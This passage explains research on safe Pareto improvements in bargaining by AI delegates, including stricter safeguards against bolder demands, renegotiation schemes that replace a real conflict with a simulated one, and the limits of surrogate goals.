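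One safeguard is for each side to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part. The agenda also considers a stricter one, under which neither side demands more than it would have if it had known in advance that the other would opt out. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone but would have demanded only 50% had it known this. It meets the first safeguard but not the second, because the prospect of a safe way out has made it greedier. If the opponent does opt out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Researchers have not settled whether both sides would insist on the stricter safeguard.

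The sides might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In a variant of the desert game, one scheme would let Aliceland annex the desert whenever the demands clash, which Bobbesia would like less than the original scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a side can accept whichever scheme the other proposes, since it will usually be better off than it would be with no scheme. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments in randomly generated games made safe improvements more common but tended to make it harder to choose between them.

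*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes "renegotiation", in which each delegate keeps its original demands but also has instructions for what to do if those demands clash with the other side's. In that case, each delegate proposes a less harmful outcome, and both accept it if their proposals match. For example, they might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Under certain conditions, each side prefers to take part, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded.

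Those conditions are demanding because each side has to be able to check what the other's delegate would have done in situations that never arose. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the offer to renegotiate made the other side bolder. The Center on Long-Term Risk also says that one of the proposed algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which makes it easier to exploit. A surrogate goal arguably works only if the principal adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment, so a firm that rushes to commit first may lose the chance to use one.

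Opponents who benefit from real danger have the least reason to agree to a simulated conflict. A leader who wins concessions by seeming willing to risk war would lose that advantage in a simulation, unless the other side's delegate feared the simulated war as much as a real one. A reckless opponent may not care about avoiding disaster. If either opponent refuses, a delegate with conditional instructions returns to its original policy, and the principal still has to decide how often that policy should yield.
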